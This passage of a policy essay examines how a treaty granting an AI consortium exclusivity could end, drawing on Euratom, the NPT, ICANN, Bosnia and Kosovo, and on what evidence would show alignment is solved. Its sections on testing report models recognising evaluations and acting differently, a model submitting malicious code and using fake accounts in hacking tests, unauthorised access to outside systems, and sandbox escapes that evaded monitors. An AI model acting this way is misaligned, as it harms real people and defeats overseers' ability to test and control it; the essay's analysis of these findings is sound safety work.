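| Votes needed out of nine | Chance of passing if each member is 90% likely to favour it | Chance of passing if each member is 50% likely to favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 77% | 2% |
| 7 | 95% | 9% |
| 6 | 99% | 25% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 50% |

If seven votes are required, a popular proposal nearly always passes. But if the members are evenly split, as they might well be when the evidence on safety is ambiguous, the proposal fails and the default applies about nine times in ten.

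Real governments don't decide independently. Close allies often vote together, which makes unanimity easier to reach than the calculation suggests. But a government that knows its vote is essential may withhold it until the others offer something in return. Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the number of signatories grows. If Finke's agreement had 33 signatories (the 32 NATO members and China), and each independently had a 90% chance of accepting a set of conditions, the chance that all of them would accept is about 3%.

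If drafters leave out an expiry rule, the consortium's monopoly continues by default until every member agrees to end it. Finke quotes the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which the parties can end a treaty in the way it provides for or by the consent of all of them. If a treaty has no provision on ending, unanimous consent is usually the only way left. A country can try to argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but it must show that nobody foresaw the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and that the change radically transforms its remaining obligations.

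The better default may change over time. In the early years, the greater danger is that exclusivity ends by accident, which favours continuing it by default. Later, the greater danger may be a monopoly that the members can no longer control, which favours requiring supporters to win a vote to extend exclusivity. A treaty could let exclusivity continue by default through the first term and expire by default after that.

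### The Euratom deadline

European governments have already set a deadline for a monopoly without specifying a default outcome. In the 1950s, six of them expected uranium to be scarce and created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, partly to share it fairly. They gave its Supply Agency the exclusive right to sign contracts for nuclear materials from inside or outside the Community, and first claim on whatever the member states produced.

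The founders knew that the market might change, so they wrote Article 76. Seven years after the treaty took effect, the Council, where member governments vote, could confirm the supply rules in their entirety. If it didn't, the article required "new provisions" on the subject. The Commission, Euratom's executive, had to propose them, and the Council had to approve them unanimously. The drafters didn't say what would happen if the Council neither confirmed the old rules nor adopted new ones.

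The seven years ran out on 31 December 1964, and the Council did neither. The Commission had proposed amendments a month earlier. France had warned that the legal position would become completely uncertain without a decision. It then began to act as if the monopoly had ended. France's atomic energy commission bought over 3.5 tonnes of enriched uranium from a German centre, as well as plutonium from Canada and Italy, without going through the Agency. In 1971 the Commission took France to the European Court of Justice.

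France had a good practical argument. The founders had planned for a shortage, but there was now a surplus of natural uranium, and the Agency's part in most contracts had become a formality. France also complained that some governments liked the delay because it spared them from thinking about their long-term supplies.

The Court ruled against France over these contracts in *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971). It refused to presume that treaty provisions had lapsed. It reasoned that the member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and given it real powers, which they could take back only under an express provision. The Council's failure to decide did not count as such a provision, and the old rules stayed in force "on a temporary basis" until the Council acted. The Court also held that the monopoly would remain just as binding even if a change in the market made it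 less necessary.

The voting rules may have made the stalemate more likely. The Commission argued in the case that the Council could confirm the old rules by a simple majority but needed unanimity to replace them, although the Court didn't rule on this point. If the Commission was right, governments that liked the monopoly could keep it with a simple majority or by doing nothing, while those that wanted a different system needed every government to agree. The seven-year clause remains in *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, a later version of the treaty text.

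This is the closest precedent for the deadline in Forethought's draft, which has the same gap. A court might treat an AI consortium differently, since Forethought's draft is explicitly interim and Euratom was meant to be permanent. A consortium might also have no court with the power to decide, so each government would act on its own reading, as France did for six years. The drafters could prevent this with one sentence stating whether exclusivity ends or continues if the members have adopted nothing by the deadline.

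### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term

The NPT is a better model of a working deadline, although its members eventually made the treaty permanent. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while all other members promise not to acquire them, so it resembles a consortium's ban on outsiders. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it to last indefinitely. As Onderco recounts, America's European allies objected because they didn't want to give up a fast-moving technology forever. Italy's representative said an "iron corset" on future generations might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with each country free to leave when it ended. The Soviets opposed such an easy exit, and the negotiators settled on 25 years.

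They also specified that after 25 years a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it "for an additional fixed period or periods". The conference could not choose to end the treaty at once. Compared with Article 76, this clause gave the parties clear options and a voting rule that prevented a few governments from blocking a decision.

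By the 1995 conference, the Europeans had accepted permanence, but many developing countries opposed it because they thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm and would do even less once the treaty had no end date. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (Du Preez, 2026) describes five options that South African diplomats, including Du Preez, put to their government before the talks. The treaty could continue indefinitely or end after one more period. It could run for successive periods, each starting automatically unless a conference decided otherwise, or each starting only after a positive vote. Or each conference could set conditions for the next period, such as progress on disarmament.

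South Africa's deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, decided that the treaty was too important to put at risk with a limited extension. South Africa therefore supported a permanent extension, along with a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review every five years. This became the basis of the deal. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) lists the promises that came with it, including a nuclear test ban treaty by September 1996 and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. Arab states also obtained a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

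On 11 May 1995 the conference adopted indefinite extension without a vote, after its president, Jayantha Dhanapala, announced that a majority for it clearly existed, as the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows. Canada had collected 111 sponsors from among the 175 delegations. But according to Du Preez, two campaign groups that reviewed the delegations' public statements counted at most 73 in favour of unconditional permanence and about 92 that wanted something else or were undecided. Malaysia told the meeting that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone against indefinite extension. It had wanted to extend the treaty in 25-year periods, which would have kept it in force while giving its members a regular chance to judge the nuclear powers.

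The countries without nuclear weapons used the end of the 25-year term to bargain for those promises, but they could do so only once. The 2000 and 2010 reviews still produced agreed steps towards disarmament. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the May 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, as those of 2015 and 2022 had over other regional disputes. The treaty remains in force despite these deadlocks, so its limits on the spread of nuclear weapons still apply even though disarmament is incomplete.

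The founders of a consortium would face the same trade-off if they promised outsiders that the monopoly would end once others could build AI safely. If exclusivity continues whether or not the consortium works towards that goal, a review gives outsiders little more than a chance to complain. If each new term depends on progress, outsiders have leverage, but a dispute about progress could end the ban while it is still needed. Mbeki thought a similar risk was too great for nuclear weapons.

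## Deciding what evidence would show that alignment is solved well enough

A treaty that ends exclusivity once AI is safe enough needs a standard of proof. Proof that the consortium's own system is safe wouldn't cover anyone else's, so before governments lift the ban, they need evidence that systems built by any developer they permit will do what people intend.

### From one safe system to many

To support the broader claim, the consortium's method has to be transferable, so that engineers who never worked there can follow written instructions and get the same result. A technique that depends on the judgement of a few gifted researchers doesn't meet this condition. The method also has to be affordable, or developers will be tempted to skip it. Finally, it has to be enforceable, which means that it leaves enough evidence in the finished model, or in the records of its training, for inspectors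 to tell whether the developer used it.

Transferability is hard to establish because the evidence has to come from other developers. Suppose ten outside teams try the method and all succeed. If 26% of developers would fail, ten successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so the trial can't rule out a failure rate of roughly one in four. Running thousands more tests on each team's model wouldn't help much, because the sample would still contain only ten developers. The teams would also need permission to train above the cap while the ban was in force.

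### Consensus, track records and lists

Expert consensus is the most familiar standard. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Before lifting their proposed halt, Scher and colleagues would similarly require a consensus that alignment methods for superintelligence work.

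Experts can consider every kind of evidence when forming a consensus, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. But their consensus shows only what they believe, and they could all share a mistake. Independent experts may also be scarce by then, since the consortium will have hired many of the best researchers and kept much of their work secret.

Experts' answers will also depend on what they are asked. Finke considers asking a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with the agreement and without it. It would make sense to end the agreement once it no longer made much difference to that risk, although Finke states the rule backwards. Governments might still reject the council's forecast because they worry about different dangers or are more willing to take risks. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce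 many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

A track record would be harder to dispute. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers aren't on course to align superintelligence, partly because developers have failed to solve much easier problems, such as preventing users from tricking models into breaking their rules and preventing models from lying or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Drafters could turn this reasoning into a standard that requires researchers to solve such problems for several years running, through several generations of models. The record would be more convincing if researchers had to publish predictions of what would go wrong before each new model was ready.

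Such a record would show that the methods keep working as models change. It might not cover the problems Scher and colleagues fear most, which may appear only when AI is so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure.

Finke also suggests a fixed list of research problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, so that everyone could see when researchers had solved the last one. But the list would reflect what experts thought important in the year they wrote it, and companies that wanted the ban lifted would work on the listed problems whether or not they still mattered. A solution could also satisfy the wording of a problem without making real systems any safer.

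### Proofs and explanations

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. Finke describes a plan by Tegmark and Omohundro that begins with interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Researchers would extract the algorithm a model had learned, then attach a proof that the algorithm meets the safety requirements. The proof might rule out harmful output or put a limit on its probability.

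A proof of safety would cover inputs that no tester had tried. Inspectors could also check it by computer without trusting the developer, so a requirement for one would be unusually easy to enforce. Finke notes that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. Current models are strong at mathematics, so finding the proofs may be easier than defining harm precisely enough to prove anything about it. Engineers can already prove that a program never writes outside its assigned memory, but they would need a mathematical theory of politics to prove that a model's advice never helps a dictator.

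Researchers could instead try to explain a model completely without proving anything about it. They would break its computation into "features", distinct concepts that become active at identifiable moments, until the features accounted for all of its output. This could reveal dangerous aims that had never affected the model's behaviour in a test. But it is hard to know when the explanation is complete, and an account of 99% of a model's computation might omit the part that contains a dangerous aim. Finke says there is no agreed way to turn complete explanation into a precise condition.

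### What a clean record can prove

In adversarial testing, skilled people try to make a model misbehave. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours looking for a way to get harmful answers to all ten questions. Nobody succeeded, although many got some harmful answers. When the challenge opened to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days.

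The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined for its first trends report. But according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a general method rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a critical-severity bypass. These results mainly concern misuse by people, and a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards could still have dangerous aims of its own.

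Finke considers an absence of incidents in real use weak evidence, because the models that people use under the cap are less capable than those developers would build without it. Governments might still prefer to rely on this evidence, but someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an incident on purpose. The count is also far from zero, as one database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

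Investigators can also miss serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests. The search found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, but it had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

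Even a perfect record only puts an upper limit on a model's likely failure rate. If a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.

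| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and most failures would do little harm. But if a single failure could kill millions of people, even three billion trials without a failure might not be enough.

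### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent and resemble ordinary use, but current models often recognise tests. Sometimes they mention the possibility in their written reasoning, and sometimes researchers can detect it only in the model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of a test for destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations.

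The rate can be much higher in alignment tests. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI published test results in December 2026 in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on it. Anthropic's automated audits of the same model used a stricter measure and found that recognising a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) notes that the figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, and complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this recognition changed the model's behaviour.

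Researchers disagree about how much models' behavior changes when they think they are being tested. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, models behaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and less often when they added it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

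Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. They prove that an average score can't reveal this difference, however many trials it includes. Suppose testers average a model's results over equal numbers of test-like and ordinary settings. A model that behaves well half the time in both settings gets the same score as one that always behaves well in tests and never in ordinary use.

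In one worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points, meaning that the model schemes that much less often in tests than in ordinary use, then its rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, far over the limit.

A large sample can also be much less informative if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of 3,000 clean trials. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/120, or 2.5%, on its failure rate in those conditions, which is 25 times the bound from all 3,000 trials. This is a pessimistic assumption, but a certifier couldn't rule it out from the test scores alone.

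AISI faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately allowed. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to push for its approval.

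Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted that run in a simulation, just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work in up to 16 places, adding evidence that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack was harmful and outside the rules. But it still attacked in every sample, even after all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

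Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A certifier who relied on interviewing them would have been badly misled about how they behave.

The seventh model, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, did much better, but nobody is sure why. Anthropic suggested that improved training may have contributed, while AISI couldn't rule out that newer models were cautious because they recognised a test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

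A model that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't always behave better. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating, on poor evidence, that its target was simulated. Certifiers therefore can't correct for a model's ability to recognize tests by assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in ordinary use than in tests.

Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. A model that does something dangerous in a test is at least capable of it, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Tests are therefore more useful for stopping a premature opening than for justifying one.

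*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a particular test, so a certifier could reject the obvious ones. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment on a model that had been trained to act differently in tests, where this adjustment made it behave as it did with real users. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI. A model given such a task would have good reason to suspect a test.

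### Results that may not carry over to stronger models

Once the ban ends, developers may build models more capable than any the consortium has tested. A method that works on today's models may fail on those, and the failure can be abrupt. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

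One such property is a model's need to write down its reasoning, which lets a monitor look for signs of bad intent. AISI tested what models could do without writing anything down, on mathematics problems graded by how long a strong student would need. 凤凰网 reports that earlier models could solve problems that take about 6 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that take about 40. A safety argument based on reading a model's reasoning could therefore be sound for one generation of models and weak for the next.

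AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are meant to limit what they can reach. A monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says, "Alignment is not solved".

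The treaty could limit each finding of safety to a range of capability. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a similar practice at AI companies, which repeat their evaluations as "effective compute" grows. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more calculations. In 2025, OpenAI's rule called for new evaluations after a twofold increase, Anthropic's after fourfold and Google DeepMind's after sixfold. A safety finding might cover models with up to twice the effective compute of those tested, and the ban would continue above that level until new evidence came in.

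### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Finke doesn't consider any of these standards sufficient by itself. A safety case would combine them in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim and a statement of its limits. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case at formal checkpoints before a government-run AGI project could move to its next stage.

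Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an example of such an argument for one company's models. One of the eight main claims in its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is that undiscovered, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

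Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of four checks would miss a hidden problem 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, all four will miss it 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If a single cause, such as test recognition, can defeat all four, they might all miss it 20% of the time. Anthropic lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than it believes.

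A safety case also has to change when new evidence appears. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the recent hacking incidents had made the company less certain. Such labels leave a lot of room for judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, though usually well, whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. One company can work like that, but rival governments would be more likely to accept a result they disliked if they had agreed on numerical thresholds beforehand, whoever judges the evidence.

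A safety case for ending exclusivity would have to cover every developer the governments meant to permit. It would need results from outside teams using the alignment method, figures for what the method costs them, and evidence that inspectors can detect developers who skip it. To test the inspectors, the consortium could ask some teams to skip the method secretly and see how many the inspectors identify. If they identified all 30 such teams, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the share they miss. Whether governments and society could cope with many developers is a separate condition.

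### How much certainty to require

Requiring zero risk before lifting the ban would make the monopoly permanent, because no evidence could ever show that the risk is zero. Governments license nuclear power stations without proof that an accident is impossible. They could set a threshold for AI in the same way, by deciding how much risk to accept and for which capabilities. The accepted risk should be very low. Scher and colleagues point out that society already takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of human extinction.

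One way to choose the threshold is to compare the risk that another year of waiting would remove with the risk it would add. Suppose opening the field now carries a 2% risk of global catastrophe, and another year of research would cut this to 1%. Suppose each year of monopoly also carries a 0.5% risk of a different disaster, such as capture by one government. Waiting removes one percentage point of risk and adds half a point, so it is worthwhile if the two disasters are equally bad. Later, another year might cut the risk of catastrophe only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Waiting would then do more harm than good, even though some risk of catastrophe remained.

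These figures are invented, and the answer depends on how much worse people think one disaster is than the other. Someone who thought extinction was ten times as bad as capture would keep waiting in both cases. But the example shows that governments can have a good reason to open the field before the risk reaches zero, and that the right time depends partly on how fast research is still reducing that risk.

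If governments open AGI development to others too early, they may not discover the mistake until it has caused harm. Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident in its own records, and in that time a published unsafe model could have spread around the world.

The harms of opening too late are easier to overlook. It would delay new medicines. It would also hurt industry and financial markets, which Scher and colleagues accept as a consequence of even their temporary halt. An impossible standard could also undermine the ban. Finke warns that a government is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom to change its mind. If a major member broke away because it saw no prospect of meeting the standard, the field would open anyway, and its developers would have no obligation to use the consortium's safety methods.

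## Testing whether governments and society are ready for other developers

People could still use an aligned AI to cause harm, and workers could still lose their jobs to it. Scher and colleagues describe several large dangers that don't require AI to have aims of its own. Malicious people could use it for cyberattacks or to develop new biological weapons, and governments could use it for mass surveillance and repression. Rapid automation could destabilise economies. A country might also start a war if it feared that a rival's AI was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive all of these, unlike a takeover by misaligned AI. But they note that people who don't worry about misalignment may support a halt because of these other dangers, and those people won't want to lift it just because researchers have solved alignment.

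Negotiators may therefore want release conditions about governments and society as well as about AI systems. For each condition, they should ask whether exclusivity reduces the harm it is meant to address. Exclusivity clearly helps against the theft of model weights, since thieves have fewer places to steal them from. It may do little about unemployment, because the consortium's own systems could replace workers whether or not anyone else may build them. The monopoly may itself be the main cause of concentrated power, so a treaty that kept the monopoly in place until power was widely shared might never let it end.

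### Regulators, chips and security

A government that licenses frontier developers must be able to stop a training run. A law granting that power is weak evidence that it can, since the regulator may lack the staff to notice a dangerous run or the political backing to halt a popular company. Better evidence would come from an unannounced drill in which the regulator orders a real run to stop and inspectors measure how long the chips keep working. A large data centre can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so a regulator that needs a week to get a court order would be too late. A government could cheat by warning the company or by picking one that had agreed to cooperate. Inspectors from other countries should therefore choose the date and the targets, which should include the country's most powerful developer.

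Regulators also have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, electricity monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the size at which the proposed ban begins. Inspectors could check the number of chips governments report against the number factories have shipped.

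Even a small gap in the count of chips could matter. Suppose the world has 20 million chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and inspectors can account for 99.9% of them. The missing 20,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours, but they would need about 19 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in Forethought's plan. A higher cap therefore makes the accounting much easier. Cheats could report working chips as scrapped, or pass off training as ordinary use of a finished model, so inspectors would have to see the scrapped chips and sample what the others were computing.

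Security against theft by a state is harder to establish. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice, and an absence of known thefts proves little. Professional attackers could try to steal decoy weights, but the best attackers work for intelligence agencies, and an agency that hopes to steal the real weights later has a reason to fail the test deliberately. Even an honest agency might hold back its best methods to avoid revealing them. A successful theft would therefore be much more informative than a failed attempt. Each developer's security also has to be very strong when there are many developers. If each of twenty-four developers independently had a 2% chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 38%.

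Some incidents will happen anyway, and governments need to show that they can respond. Inspectors could release a harmless imitation of a stolen model and time how long each government takes to notice it, warn the others and get it withdrawn. The scenario would need to be kept secret, because officials who knew it in advance could rehearse. Counting real incidents would be an even worse measure than a rehearsed test, because a government can lower the count by not looking for them.

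Defenders also need time to act before a dangerous capability spreads. If the consortium had a model that was very good at finding software flaws, governments could keep other developers below that capability until hospitals, banks and power grids had used the model to repair their systems. Inspectors could check progress by trying to break into a random sample of organisations. This would tell them more than counting the repairs that software companies publish, because many organisations are slow to install them. If inspectors failed to break into any of 300 randomly chosen hospitals, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the share still vulnerable to those attacks. Inspectors would need to compile the list of hospitals themselves, because a government could improve its score by leaving out its oldest ones.

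### Jobs, power and peace

Broader social conditions are harder to write. Finke suggests that each signatory could have to submit a report in a set format, which might contain contingency plans for the effects of advanced AI at home and a public account of how the country will act abroad. Anyone can check whether a report has arrived, but a government can submit a plan it does not intend to follow. If ending the monopoly required a report from every signatory, a single late government could also delay it. Countries in the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, and Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

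An unemployment target would be a poor sunset condition, partly because the official rate can fall when people give up looking for work. Inspectors could instead test whether a government can support people who lose their jobs suddenly, for example by having one region process a year's worth of benefit claims in a month. This would test whether payments arrive, but not whether people can live well without work.

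To limit concentrated power, a treaty could cap the share of computing power that any one company or government controls, though owners might hide their control behind shell companies. The treaty could also require that courts be able to force the police and army to disclose how they use AI. Past cases in which the government lost and obeyed the ruling are better evidence that courts have this power than a constitution that promises it.

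International stability may be impossible to certify. Rival governments can test an emergency hotline or let inspectors check that people still control nuclear launches, but no inspection can prove that a government won't attack next year.

### The internet's naming system

Governments have set conditions for ending outside authority before, with widely varying results. One success involved the system that translates website names into the numbers computers use to find each other. The United States had overseen the system's central records since the internet's early days, and from 2000 the non-profit ICANN managed them under contract to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

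In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role if the people who ran and used the internet could agree on a suitable plan. The plan needed broad support, and NTIA would not accept a replacement led by governments. The plan also had to support decision-making shared among companies, engineers, governments and users, keep the system secure and stable, satisfy its customers, and keep the internet open.

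NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) describes how officials assessed a plan against criteria such as "keep the internet open", which is about as vague as "prepare society for AI". They worked with other agencies to turn each criterion into detailed questions, then recorded an answer to every question with reasons and citations to the plan. Outside experts in corporate governance checked whether a government or another group could capture ICANN. The plan took two years and more than 600 meetings and calls, and it gave customers a way to replace ICANN if it performed badly. NTIA extended its contract by a year to allow for this work and could have extended it by another three.

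The handover took place on 1 October 2016. A commentary on Mondaq had named scepticism in Congress as the most likely remaining obstacle, but NTIA wanted to leave and needed no new law. It also gave up very little. NTIA describes its role as clerical, because it checked that ICANN had followed the agreed procedures but had no discretion over the changes themselves. An AI consortium could copy the method of turning broad principles into answerable questions, but it would be giving up something far more valuable. NTIA's questions also concerned a written plan, which is much easier to judge than whether a society is ready for AI.

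### Bosnia's unfinished list

The Office of the High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina has been much harder to close. The 1995 Dayton Peace Agreement created it after the Bosnian war. The High Representative can impose laws and remove public officials (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). In 2008 the Peace Implementation Council, the group of countries and organisations that oversees the agreement, set five objectives and two conditions for closing the office, known as "5+2".

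The objectives were to settle the ownership of state property and of military property, complete an arbitration ruling on the Brčko district, put public finances on a sustainable footing and entrench the rule of law. Bosnia also had to sign an association agreement with the European Union and receive a favourable assessment from the Council's Steering Board. The EU agreement was easy to check, and Bosnia signed it in June 2008. The state property objective is less clear-cut, because the central state and the mainly Serb region, Republika Srpska, both claim the property, and the dispute is partly about how much of a state Bosnia should be. The Board's assessment is a matter of judgement, so the Board could keep the office open even if Bosnia completed everything else.

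Eighteen years later the office is still open. When High Representative Christian Schmidt announced his departure in May 2026, the office's website said he had hoped to leave with the 5+2 agenda complete, but critical reforms remained (OHR, 2026). The Steering Board could not agree on a successor because the United States and EU countries wanted different people (Spahic, *Europe and US clash over name*, 2026). The board made Schmidt's deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from 1 July and aimed to fill the post by 14 July (Federalna, *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH*, 2026). On 2 December Crishock was still acting High Representative and still calling for a settlement on state property (Sarajevo Times, *Crishock after the PIC Session*, 2026).

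Republika Srpska's leaders want the High Representative's office closed, but they can keep it open by refusing a property deal. People who see the office as protection against the country's break-up lose little while the deal is stalled. The office's powers may also weaken the incentive to compromise, because politicians who expect a High Representative to impose a law have less reason to negotiate one. An AI consortium could have a similar effect if it handled every security problem and emergency itself, because national regulators would get no practice in handling them.

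Russia and China want the office closed. Western members of the UN Security Council have traditionally opposed any timetable that ignores the 5+2 agenda, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). But the EU and the United States now want the office closed too, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said in remarks reported in July by Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). In October Christopher Geidt, a former private secretary to Queen Elizabeth II, proposed appointing a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline, according to Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026). The office may therefore close because governments have tired of the conditions, whether or not Bosnia has met them.

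### Kosovo's shorter supervision

Kosovo's International Civilian Office lasted less than five years. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008 and accepted supervision under a plan by the UN envoy Martti Ahtisaari. The office could annul laws and dismiss officials until a steering group of countries that recognised Kosovo found that the country had carried out the plan. The plan was long but specific, and much of it consisted of laws to pass and institutions to create, including new municipalities with Serb majorities and protection for Orthodox religious sites.

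Kosovo's government wanted full sovereignty and could pass most of the laws itself. Serbia and Russia rejected the plan, but neither had a seat in the steering group. In 2012 the group found that Kosovo had substantially carried out the plan. Supervision ended that September, and the office closed by the end of the year. Kosovo's government still did not control the mainly Serb north, where important parts of the plan had not been put into practice. NATO troops and an EU police and justice mission stayed in the country, so the supporting governments could close the office without giving up all their influence.

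| | Internet naming | Bosnia | Kosovo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the conditions | Broad principles that officials turned into detailed questions | Mixed, from a signed agreement to a general assessment | Mostly specific laws and institutions |
| Who could block the ending | NTIA, or Congress by passing a law | Bosnian politicians and members of the Steering Board | Kosovo's parliament and the steering group |
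| Who gained from delay | Americans who wanted to keep US oversight | Opponents of a property deal and people who relied on the office for protection | Few people with a say in the decision |
| Result | Handover after two and a half years | Still open after 18 years | Closed after less than five years |

Precise conditions helped, but incentives probably mattered more. In Kosovo and the internet case, the people who had to do most of the work wanted the outside authority to end. In Bosnia, some of the people who had to agree preferred the dispute to the available settlement. Three cases aren't enough to prove that incentives explain the different outcomes, and Bosnia's recent war made agreement harder anyway.

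### When the list is too long

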